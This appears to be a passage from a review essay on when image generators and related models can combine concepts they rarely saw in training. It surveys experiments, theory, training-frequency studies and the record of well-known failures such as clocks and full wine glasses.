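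The number of pictures per pair mattered much less. With totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 pictures, accuracy rose consistently with the share of pairs in training, but extra pictures of the same pairs didn't reliably improve it. Which pairs were missing also mattered little. Sethi and colleagues drew the training pairs at random five times at 50% coverage of the smallest grid, and the models scored 100% four times and 87.5% once.

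Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, had already found the same pattern in networks that recognize pictures instead of generating them. They also proved why so few combinations can be enough. Suppose a network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the list for a coloured shape is the sum of one list for the colour and one for the shape. Then

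blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle,

so the network can work out the fourth combination from the other three. With this additive structure, two combinations per value are enough to get every other combination right. But networks trained on only a few combinations did not develop the structure. It appeared only when training covered many of them, so a network needs much more variety to discover the rule than it would need to apply it. Uselis and colleagues found that large ready-made vision models have the structure only in part.

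If this carries over to photographs, training a generator on pictures of many kinds of containers filled to many different levels might help it draw a full wine glass, but adding another million pictures of half-full wine glasses would not.

Most pairs of skills in the Lab improved with coverage, but shape and count did not. Even with 75% of the combinations in training, the shapes were right in 10.0% of the pictures of unseen combinations and the count in 46.4%. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The grid is also very small, with four shapes and three counts, so even at 75% coverage each count occurred with only three shapes on average. When the researchers combined count with colour, each count occurred with six colours, and count accuracy reached 97.4%. A shortage of variety may explain part of the failure, though nobody has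 tested this with a larger set of shapes.

By contrast, when a request put an object outside the training positions, the model often got other properties wrong as well, even though those were within their own ranges. In models trained on pairs of skills, size accuracy fell from 99.7% to 8.9% and rotation accuracy from 100% to 54.4%. In a model trained on four skills, an out-of-range position reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32.0% but left colour at 100%. Out-of-range sizes did not have this effect. Someone who saw a misshapen square near the edge of a picture might conclude that the model has a blind spot for squares, when the problem is the square's position.

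### How the ability to combine develops

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) followed a diffusion model through training to see when it would start to combine features. The training images showed a large red circle and three other kinds of object, one differing from the circle in shape, one in colour and one in size. The model learned to draw these four first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could combine two of the changes, as in a small blue circle. After about 40, it could combine all three and draw a small blue triangle, an ability that appeared quite suddenly.

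Their explanation is that a picture is correct only if every property is correct, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each part. They illustrated this with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning a given component at each step, and learns the components independently, the probability that it has learned all n of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

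With p = 0.05 and three components, the model has a 40% chance of having learned any given component after 10 steps, but only a 6% chance of having learned all three. These chances rise to 64% and 26% after 20 steps, and to 87% and 66% after 40. Between steps 10 and 40, the chance of having learned a given component about doubles, while the chance of having learned all three grows about tenfold. A forecaster who tested only the combination would see almost nothing and then a rapid rise, while tests of the components would have shown steady progress.

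The formula depends on the components being independent, but later results show that they sometimes are not. In Sethi and colleagues' models of position and size, size accuracy was 21.8% when only the size was out of range, and 2.8% when the position was out of range too. Multiplying separately measured accuracies would overestimate what such a model can do.

Okawa and colleagues also found that the choice of training examples can matter a lot when there are few of them. In one training set of four kinds of object, the only small ones were blue triangles. The model then drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and fine-tuning on missing combinations did not fix this. In other tests, about ten examples of a colour were enough for the model to learn to change an object's colour, but learning to change its shape required more. They suggested that developers who remove harmful material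 from training data might not have to remove all of it, as long as what remains is below the threshold at which a model learns it. That would be useful if it held for large models, but the threshold differed between colour and shape even for these simple objects, and they warn against applying their results directly to large generators.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested whether a model can have an ability before ordinary requests bring it out. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested them on small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of their five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. But all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps when the researchers either exaggerated the colour in the request or added a "blue" component to the model's internal representation of it. Neither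 method worked earlier, which is good evidence that the methods drew on something the model had learned rather than supplying the answer themselves. They found something similar with photographs of celebrities. After two million steps, their model still did not produce women in hats on request, but it did when they changed its internal representation.

The researchers also removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. As they removed it from more descriptions, the triangles the model drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and eventually red. Leaving a property out of captions can therefore lead a model to associate that property with the object, even if the pictures are unchanged. This supports the idea that missing caption details contribute to image generators' trouble drawing left-handed writers.

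Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested whether other kinds of image generator combine properties as well as diffusion models do. One of these, MaskGIT, represents a picture as codes from a fixed list and predicts the missing ones, much as a language model predicts words from a fixed vocabulary. It struggled with combinations that diffusion models handled. Changing its output from codes to continuous values closed most of the gap, so the training data alone do not determine what a model can combine. The researchers also have preliminary evidence from a language task, but it is too early to say whether language models have the same weakness. They also confirmed that complete descriptions matter. When they left each property out of the training descriptions 10% of the time, diffusion models failed on several unseen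 combinations, even when given complete requests after training.

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from one example of an unseen combination, looked for related patterns that a trained model already represented, and combined them to generate more pictures of that kind. This worked better than using the example alone or the closest category from training. Because the example supplies information, as reference photographs do in SeedSelect, the result is evidence that models contain reusable parts, but it doesn't show that an ordinary prompt could have produced the combination.

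### A theory of when combination works

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, offers an explanation of why some models can combine things and others cannot. The experiments use computer-drawn scenes with one to three objects, and test whether a model can draw more objects at requested places. Three models had the same design and training pictures, and differed only in how they received the locations:

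- A grid that marked every object in the scene allowed the model to draw up to seven objects.
- A list of coordinates for every object allowed up to three, the most it had seen.
- A grid that marked only one randomly chosen object allowed up to two.

These limits are generous because they include any number at which the model sometimes succeeds. Even so, the model went beyond its training data with some request formats but not others.

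The theory concerns the score, the gradient ∇ log p(x | c) of the log-probability of a picture x given a request c. It describes how to change each pixel to make the picture more probable. A diffusion model's noise estimate is the score with a different sign and scale, so a model that estimates the noise correctly has also learned the score.

Suppose a request has two parts, c₁ and c₂, which control separate regions of the picture, x₁ and x₂. If the regions are independent of each other and of the background, the probability splits into a product:

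p(x | c₁, c₂) = p × p(x₁ | c₁) × p(x₂ | c₂).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the gradient with respect to a pixel in the first region, only the log p(x₁ | c₁) term remains, because the terms for the background and the second region do not contain that pixel. The correct change to the pixel therefore depends only on its own region and that region's part of the request. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel separately, so this remains true at every noise level.

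A model that has learned this local rule from scenes with up to three objects can apply it to seven, because each object is still a familiar problem. Bradley proved that the reverse also holds, so a distribution splits up in this way exactly when its score is local in this sense. The proof does not show that training will find the local rule, and many other rules fit scenes of one to three objects equally well.

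Measurements of the trained models agree with the theory. The model that reached seven objects relied mainly on nearby parts of the request, and the other two did not. Bradley then built the local rule into the design of the model that had managed two objects, and it reached nine with the same pictures and request format. This is strong evidence that locality caused the improvement, at least in these scenes.

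The assumptions are demanding, because shadows, reflections and overlapping objects all break the independence between regions. A fill level and the glass around it share the same part of the picture, so this version of the theory does not cover the wine glass. Bradley extends it to cases where the parts are separate in a model's internal features instead of its pixels, as an animal and an artistic style might be. The evidence for this extension is much weaker. The theory requires zero similarity between the internal effects of concepts that combine perfectly, but in SDXL the average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. SDXL also rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat in their requested places.

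### Sparse data and unlimited data

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how far combination can go. In June, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argued that plain diffusion models often cannot produce new combinations. By "plain" they mean models with standard training and no design features to help with combination. Their method of combining takes place after training. If P₀ describes an empty room, P₁ a room with a couch and P₂ a room with a painting, then under certain assumptions the room with both has a probability proportional to

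P₁ × P₂ / P₀.

The corresponding score is S₁ + S₂ − S₀, so in principle one could generate the combination without ever training on it.

The formula for the scores holds for clean pictures but generally not for the noisy intermediate ones, and the model's estimates of S₀, S₁ and S₂ are inexact. Soiffer and colleagues separated these two sources of error by using points on a plane, where they could calculate the correct answer. One training distribution spread out horizontally, another vertically, and the base was compact. The correct combination spreads out in both directions, so many of its points are in corners that the training data rarely reach. This example satisfies the independence assumption, so simple addition works when the scores are exact.

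With exact scores, the generated points were at an average distance of 0.11 from the correct distribution. With scores that a model had learned from 10,000 samples, the distance was 0.39. A correction method that generates many candidates and favours those with the highest calculated weights raised the distance to 2.82 with 256 candidates. The method had nothing to correct in this example, so it amplified the errors in the learned scores. When the combination lay well within the training data, the distance was only 0.07 without correction.

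Another experiment used pictures of rooms. In the hard version, about 1.7% of the pictures in each training condition contained both objects, so the combination was rare but not absent. Couches and paintings sometimes appeared together in the generated pictures. Couches and coffee tables, which compete for the same floor space, never did in the examples shown. Many of the objects were badly distorted.

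Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that in some such cases no technique applied after training can generate the combination efficiently. Their exact results concern simple distributions, and they suggest that different designs or further training could avoid the problem.

In November, Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026) proved a much more optimistic result in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*. They assume that hidden factors Z, such as colour and size, determine the data X through an unknown function f, so that X = f(Z) + noise. The model trains on data from several environments. In the base environment every factor averages zero, and in each of the others one factor has a different average. With two factors, the averages are (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the aim is to generate data for (a, a).

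The shifted environments are necessary because a model cannot identify the factors from the base data alone. Colour and size could be swapped or mixed without changing the overall distribution. Shifting one factor at a time removes this ambiguity. Once a model has learned f, it can apply f to any combination of factors. With d factors, d + 1 environments are enough for all 2^d combinations of shifted and unshifted factors. For 20 factors, 21 environments are enough for more than a million combinations.

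The guarantee needs a lot in return:

- The factors are independent and follow normal distributions.
- The training procedure has information on which factor moved in each environment, and by how much.
- The function f never stretches or squeezes distances by more than a fixed multiple, so different factors always give different data.
- The data have exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, which is far from true of photographs.
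- Training finds a network that is almost the best possible fit.
- The number of samples grows without limit.

This result does not contradict Soiffer and colleagues, partly because it assumes normal distributions and unlimited samples. A normal distribution has no outer edge, so every combination of factors has some chance, however small, of occurring in training. If a = 5 and each factor has a standard deviation of 1, an unshifted factor reaches 5 about once in 3.5 million samples. A model trained on unlimited data would eventually get enough of these cases to learn f there, but 10,000 samples would include almost none. Soiffer and colleagues found that learned scores fail in such sparse regions.

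Bradley's successful models avoid the problem in another way. A scene with nine objects never occurs in training, but each small part of it resembles parts of the training scenes. A model that uses only the relevant part therefore works with inputs similar to its training data. A plain model may or may not learn to do this. Bradley's model with the full grid learned it without any special design, but the one that managed only two objects needed a design change. Soiffer and colleagues' conjecture is consistent with both results, since it covers only certain cases and excludes designs built for combination.

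None of the three results gives a distance that one could apply to a released generator. Using them would require knowing how the model separates the parts of a request, how much relevant data it was trained on, and whether it learned the right rule.

### No single extrapolation distance

Even within the Visual Generative Lab, which property has the highest accuracy outside its training range depends on how distance is measured. Rotation has the highest average, but size was tested relatively further out. Sethi and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the width of the training range. For values no more than one-sixth of that width beyond the edge, accuracy was 100% for size, 68.0% for rotation and 29.7% for position.

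Three changes to the standard model also affect each skill differently, as the next table shows for accuracy outside the training range. Rotary encoding represents the requested number by rotating a list of values. AdaLN uses the request to adjust the network's internal activity instead of adding it to the input. Compression turns each picture into a shorter code, which the model then processes.

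| Model | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Rotary encoding | 9.9% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| AdaLN | 31.0% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Compressed pictures | 7.1% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 48.8% |

A U-Net, an older type of network, reached 79.6% on count but only 11.2% on rotation, which is what copying the nearest angle would give. Spacing the training angles 30° apart instead of 1° also lowered rotation accuracy outside the range, to 14.7% in a single run. When Sethi and colleagues combined rotation with position, using only four training angles and a different encoding, it was 0%. Accuracy on the same skill outside its training range can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the encoding, the training values and the seed.

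Replacing numbers with sentences lowered accuracy the most. With a standard text encoder, accuracy on unseen sizes fell from 96.8% to 13.3% inside the training range, well below what copying would achieve, and to zero outside it. This was only one run, but it fits the clock repair, which worked with numbers but not with words. A released generator's failure with a text prompt may therefore have little to do with how far the rest of the model could extrapolate.

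Performance inside the training range is a poor predictor of these limits. Across the designs and seeds that Sethi and colleagues tried, it was only weakly related to extrapolation for size and position. For rotation, every design scored 100% inside the range, so these scores could not predict differences in extrapolation.

The results also do not transfer neatly to released generators. Sethi and colleagues asked eight of them for red circles and arrows. The best, FLUX.2 klein, placed 89.4% of circles correctly and got 74.4% of arrows and 58% of counts right. None followed the requested size better than chance, although size was the skill the small models extended most reliably over short distances. To estimate from a failure how far a request lies from the training data, a forecaster would therefore need a separate conversion for each skill, encoding, architecture and training run. For a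 commercial model, the last three are usually hidden or impossible to repeat.

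## Predicting success from how often concepts occur in training data

Counting how often the concepts in a request occur in the training data is a cruder method than measuring distance. It works for both large and small models, as long as the training data is public, and it produces a number before anyone runs the test. Of existing methods, frequency studies come closest to a calibrated forecast of generalization, one whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted successes happen.

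### Exponentially more data for linear gains

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public collections of captioned pictures. The concepts were mostly nouns, such as "goldfish" and "hat", from 27 standard tests. The researchers searched the captions for each concept, used an image-tagging model to look for it in the pictures, and counted a picture only if the concept appeared in both. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

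The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP. CLIP is a recognition system that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count).

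Suppose b is 10 percentage points and a model recognizes a concept with 100 training pictures 40% of the time. It would then recognize a concept with 1,000 pictures 50% of the time, one with 10,000 pictures 60%, and one with 100,000 pictures 70%. The first ten-point gain takes 900 extra pictures, the second 9,000 and the third 90,000, which is what "exponentially more data for linear gains" means. The formula can't be used for concepts with no training pictures, because zero has no logarithm, yet those are the concepts the forecasting argument is about.

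The trend remained when the researchers used a model whose training data excluded the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial pictures. But neither result rules out the possibility that rare concepts are inherently harder. The rarest ones included the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which many people would also confuse with similar animals. The trend comes from comparing different concepts within a model, not from tracking one concept as its pictures increase, so adding pictures of wormsnakes might help more or less than the formula suggests.

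The evidence on generators is also less direct, because the main result concerns how attractive the pictures were, and an attractive picture of the wrong bird could score well. But separate ratings of how well the pictures matched their prompts showed similar trends.

Later studies mostly find that models do worse on rare things, but their results differ on the shape of the curve. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that image generators need about 200 to 600 pictures of a person's face or an artist's style before they can imitate it, which is closer to a threshold than a steady rise. The curve may also change as models improve. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 versions of CLIP on 290 of the rarest concepts. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of more familiar objects, but the gap appeared to narrow for larger models. A forecaster who applied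 a small model's curve to a large one would probably underestimate how well the large model handles rare concepts.

### Objects that never occurred together

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) extended the method to new combinations of objects. They used two standard sets of captioned photographs and a list of 945 objects. For each test example, they counted the image-caption pairs in the training data that contained all of its objects. They called the combination new if that count was zero and each object occurred at least once in training. Because the test photographs were real, the combinations were at least plausible.

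CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, and succeeded if the correct one was among its top ten choices. New combinations made up 17% to 44% of the examples when the search started from a caption. The figure was 89% to 98% when it started from a photograph, since photographs contain many background objects that captions leave out.

To predict success, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of the objects' training counts. For an example x with n objects, the formula is

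f_avg(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts the average into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s)),

where s is the average frequency and a and b are chosen to fit the results. They repeated this for eleven CLIP models of different sizes and two types of network, trained on collections of between 3 million and 400 million pairs.

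The models did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when the search started from a caption, and slightly worse on new combinations when it started from a photograph. In every case, the average frequency of the separate objects predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them, as long as it has seen each one often enough.

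However, the definition of "new" was loose. A training picture of a dog beside a bench did not count as containing both if the caption mentioned only the dog. An example with three objects counted as new if the three had never occurred together, even if every pair had. The researchers also fitted a curve to each set of results after the tests, so the probabilities are not yet forecasts. A stricter test would fit the curve on known combinations, or on older models, and then check its predictions for new ones.

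Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations matter even when the separate objects are common. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(A, B) = log [ p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ].

Researchers generated 200,000 pictures of paired concepts and asked CLIP to identify one concept in each. They compared its accuracy with each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two concepts occur together in the training data than they would by chance. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model they tested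 and 13.4 for the largest. Flaws in the generated pictures of odd pairs could have exaggerated the effect, but there was still a gap of 10 points when the researchers instead pasted small pictures of unrelated objects onto real photographs.

These results weaken but do not overturn the claim that CLIP learns objects independently. Qu and Xie compared the extremes of a wide range and required CLIP's first choice to be correct, while Wiedemer and colleagues allowed ten choices, which could hide a moderate effect. CLIP evidently recognizes many unfamiliar combinations, with some loss of accuracy.

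### Two pairs with the same score

The geometric mean has a questionable consequence. Suppose one pair consists of an object with 1,000,000 training pictures and an object with 100, while both objects in another pair have 10,000. The averages are

√(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000 and √(10,000 × 10,000) = 10,000,

so the formula predicts the same success rate for both. This seems unlikely if the model barely knows the rarer object.

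Wiedemer and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that a model has to recognize each object separately, so the chances multiply. But multiplying them does not generally give equal predictions. Suppose the chance of recognizing an object is 15% times the base-10 logarithm of its count, consistent with the straight-line trend. The chance is then 30% for 100 pictures, 60% for 10,000 and 90% for 1,000,000.

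| Assumption | 1,000,000 and 100 pictures | 10,000 and 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Success depends on the geometric mean | same as the other pair | same as the other pair |
| The model must recognize both objects, independently | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| The rarer object alone sets the limit | 30% | 60% |

The first two assumptions agree if each object's chance is proportional to some power of its count, because f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ = (f₁ × f₂)ᵏ. Under the straight-line trend, the balanced pair does better.

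Wiedemer and colleagues call underrepresented objects the bottleneck, which is true in the sense that raising a pair's average takes fewer new pictures of the rarer object than of the common one. Adding 900 pictures of the rarer object would raise the first pair's average to about 31,600, while getting the same result with the common object would take nine million. But the formula also lets a common object make up for a rare one without limit. A pair with 100 million pictures of one object and a single picture of the other would also score 10,000.

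*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took an image generator that had not seen certain objects, fine-tuned it on pictures of each object separately, and asked for both together. The geometric means in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Pair | Training pictures of each | Geometric mean | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 and 30 | 300 | 16% |
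| | 15,000 and 150 | 1,500 | 20% |
| | 150 and 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 and 100 | 316 | 28% |
| | 5,000 and 500 | 1,581 | 20% |
| | 500 and 500 | 500 | 64% |

For the piano and submarine, the training set with the lowest average count had the highest success rate. The rarer object's count cannot explain the result either, since with 150 pictures of it the success rate was 20% in one run and 56% in another. Each percentage comes from only 25 prompts, but the advantage of the balanced sets is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

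Still, this may contradict the formula less than it seems to. The unbalanced runs lasted 20,000 steps whatever the size of the dataset. If the balanced runs did too, the rarer object made up half of the training instead of about 1%, so the model trained on the same 150 pictures far more often. If the formula uses shares of training instead of numbers of pictures, the geometric mean is about 0.10 for the unbalanced piano and submarine sets and 0.50 for the balanced one, which is the right order. Forecasters may therefore need to know how often a model trained on each picture as well as how many pictures there were.

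The training method also matters. In the same study, giving rare concepts more weight during training raised success on a test of difficult combinations from 46.2% to 62.9%, with the same model design and training pictures.

### Common objects in rare configurations

Image generators have trouble with clocks and wine glasses even though both objects are common, so counting how often an object occurs would not predict these well-known blind spots. When Cazzaniga asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks, with the times written in digits, all three clocks were right in only 34% of the pictures.

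The CLIP results do not settle this, because they concern objects rather than attributes or relations, and because CLIP recognizes images rather than generating them. It can match a picture of a brim-full wine glass to the words "wine glass" without registering the level of the wine, while a generator has to draw the wine at some level. Wiedemer and colleagues think their results may extend to the attributes of a single object, but they did not test this.

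A more relevant count may be how often a configuration occurs given the object:

share = pictures of the object in that configuration / all pictures of the object.

In a hypothetical collection of a million clock pictures, half show 10:10 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 719 times. Each of those times would have about 695 pictures, which is more than the 200 to 600 that seem to be enough for a face, but only 0.07% of the total. A collection ten times as large with the same mixture would have about 6,950 pictures of each of those times, still 0.07% of the total. Larger collections should gradually remove the blind spot if success depends on the number of pictures, but if it depends on the share, they won't unless someone changes the mixture.

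*RADIANCE* (2026) calls a shortage of this kind "compositional rarity" and argues that an object's usual appearance can suppress an unusual attribute, even when the model can produce the object and the attribute separately. The fine-tuning results above fit this, since five times as many pictures in the same proportions made no clear difference. The experiments on coloured shapes also fit, since a wider range of combinations helped more than extra pictures of the same ones.

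But the share cannot be the whole explanation. Teotia and colleagues linked it only to what a generator draws by default, and generators drew many attributes when prompted that they seldom drew by default. The two larger generators in their study drew less varied pictures than the smaller ones when the prompt didn't specify an attribute, but followed explicit requests better. Some requests, such as one for an upside-down bowl, failed with every generator.

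How often captions mention the configuration may also matter. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out that people rarely write down what seems obvious or unimportant. They searched about two billion captioned pictures for words such as "left of", then checked samples by hand. Only about 0.1% of the captions described a spatial relation visible in the picture, and a similar share described something as absent.

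Even 0.1% of two billion is about two million examples, which would be plenty for most objects. Yet CLIP models trained on this collection scored only 26% to 31% on a four-way test of spatial relations, where guessing would get 25%. Performance did not improve with larger models or more data. Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look very different. If so, the number of examples needed depends on how consistently a word changes the picture, and no single frequency curve will cover both objects and configurations.

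Training on more counting examples helped a little. Kamath and colleagues took a model that answers questions about pictures and fine-tuned it on data in which 39% of examples involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

None of these studies counts clocks by the time they show or wine glasses by how full they are. A researcher could make these counts in a public training set, separately for pictures and captions, and compare them with how well a generator trained on that set draws each time and fill level. This would show whether frequency in pictures or frequency in captions predicts blind spots.

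### Frequency in language models

Language models also know more about common things. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted people, places and other entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the expected facts about the least documented group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most documented. The accuracy of the facts it produced stayed between 75% and 79%, so for this model rarity led mainly to omissions.

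*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went beyond correlation by changing the training data. The researchers trained small language models on ordinary text mixed with comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. When the researchers made the countries appear about equally often, this tendency weakened and the models learned the correct method sooner.

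The models never learned the method when comparisons made up 0.01% of the data, but they did at 0.1%. Larger models trained on ordinary text went through similar phases, although not every phase appeared in every case. Frequency can therefore predict a model's answers well at one stage of training but much less well later.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure much like the blind spots, in small language models trained on invented biographies. The models could give a person's birthday or closest friend about 97% of the time, but could give the closest friend's birthday only about 1% of the time. Adding combined facts to the training data raised accuracy to as much as 76% for the people those facts described, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Counting the separate facts would have wrongly predicted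 success, just as counting clocks does. However, these models had to answer without first writing out the intermediate step.

It is unclear which count works best for text. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that one measure of how simply a language model represents relations between things has a rank correlation of 0.57 with the frequency of the answer, 0.46 with how often subject and answer occur together, and 0.45 with how often the answer occurs given the subject.

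Later training can also change how much a model gains from a few examples. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes models that learned two operations, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They learned to combine the operations only if the original training included some combined examples, but a 2.5% share was enough for 75% accuracy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve arithmetic puzzles with a pattern that the researchers had withheld from that stage. The original model could already write the pattern, but very rarely used it on the right puzzles. Counting examples in the original data might have shown that the pattern was familiar, but would not have predicted when the model would learn to use it.

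## How long documented failures last

The fourth premise of the forecasting argument is that a limit lasts long enough to be useful for forecasting. Frequency counts can't test this because they describe a model at one moment, but it can be checked against the results of prompts that people have repeated on successive image generators since 2022. This record is patchy, since much of it comes from individuals who tried each prompt a few times, and nearly all of it concerns failures that somebody had already noticed.

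### Davis's seventeen prompts

In autumn 2022, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, described DALL-E 2's trouble with the parts of bodies and objects. Davis repeated 17 of their prompts on ChatGPT in November 2024 and again in July 2025. He gave it three attempts at each prompt, and after a wrong picture he described the error.

By Davis's count, ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 requests in November 2024. It repeatedly failed to draw a rabbit with four ears. When he asked for a violin without a bridge, it drew the bridge three times, even though its text correctly explained that the strings would lie flat. In July 2025, it got both right at the first attempt. Davis found that four of the 11 failures remained: an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, a coffee cup with many holes, a bicycle with orange pedals and a bicycle with no wheels. A new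 request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, also failed.

Some of this improvement could be luck. A model that draws something correctly 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, so a few prompts might change from failure to success even if the model hadn't changed. Davis was also the only judge, and two of the seven repairs came only after he had corrected earlier attempts. But the improvement was probably real, because luck would also have turned some successes into failures, and none of the six prompts that worked in November 2024 failed in July 2025.

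Seven of the eleven failures disappeared in eight months, which implies a half-life of about five and a half months if the rate was steady. But at most six of the 17 had disappeared in the previous two years, which implies a half-life of more than three years. No steady rate fits both periods, probably because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image tool in March 2025 and fixed many failures at once. A forecaster who looked at the record in November 2024 would have seen slow progress shortly before most of the remaining failures disappeared.

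### A three-year bet

The best-documented case is a $100 bet that the blogger Scott Alexander made in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. DALL-E 2 could draw the things in a complicated prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems within months. Vitor thought these errors occurred because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

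Alexander sets out the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. There were five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
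- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Other graders' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | – |
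| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that Alexander had won |

Alexander first declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024, Chen's team also graded pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, another generator. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that nine of the ten cat pictures were now right, but bells on tails and keys in mouths were still wrong. A blog post, *Checking in on Scott's composition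 image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, based on only four pictures per prompt. Alexander counted three from what were apparently the same pictures.

The date a model first reached the threshold therefore depends on the grader. It was September 2022 or December 2024 by Alexander's own count, and June 2025 by the official one. Depending on the grader, this failure lasted anywhere from three months to three years, a gap as large as any difference between the models. Only GPT-4o's result was clear enough to settle the dispute. It got every scene right on the first try, and the judge questioned only whether a yellow tint made the ball look less red.

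Forecasters erred in both directions. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community gave a 90% chance that a model would win in 2023, as judged by Chen, but none did. The outcome depended partly on how strictly Chen graded, though DALL-E 3 did still fail on three prompts. Vitor was too pessimistic, since the systems that eventually succeeded were far from human-level AI.

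### Wine glasses, clocks and left hands since 2025

Soon after O'Connor's video about the wine glass failure, OpenAI released a new image tool that mostly overcame it. The journalist Ben Patterson tried the same prompt on several products that week, in an article that the blog jemodusuntv reposted as *I Asked ChatGPT for a Full Glass of Wine*. ChatGPT filled the glass fairly reliably, but Google's Imagen 3, Grok 3, Microsoft's Copilot and Flux did not. ChatGPT still showed another well-known blind spot, failing when Patterson asked for clocks set to particular times.

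The failure with clocks lasted longer. The photography press was writing about image generators' tendency to draw clocks at 10:10 by January 2025, as the references in Cazzaniga show. OpenAI's next major image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, came out on 21 April 2026. The newsletter Nanobits reported in *ChatGPT Images 2.0* that the model drew the requested time where older models had reverted to 10:10. That report rests on a few examples, and another model may have passed earlier without anyone writing about it.

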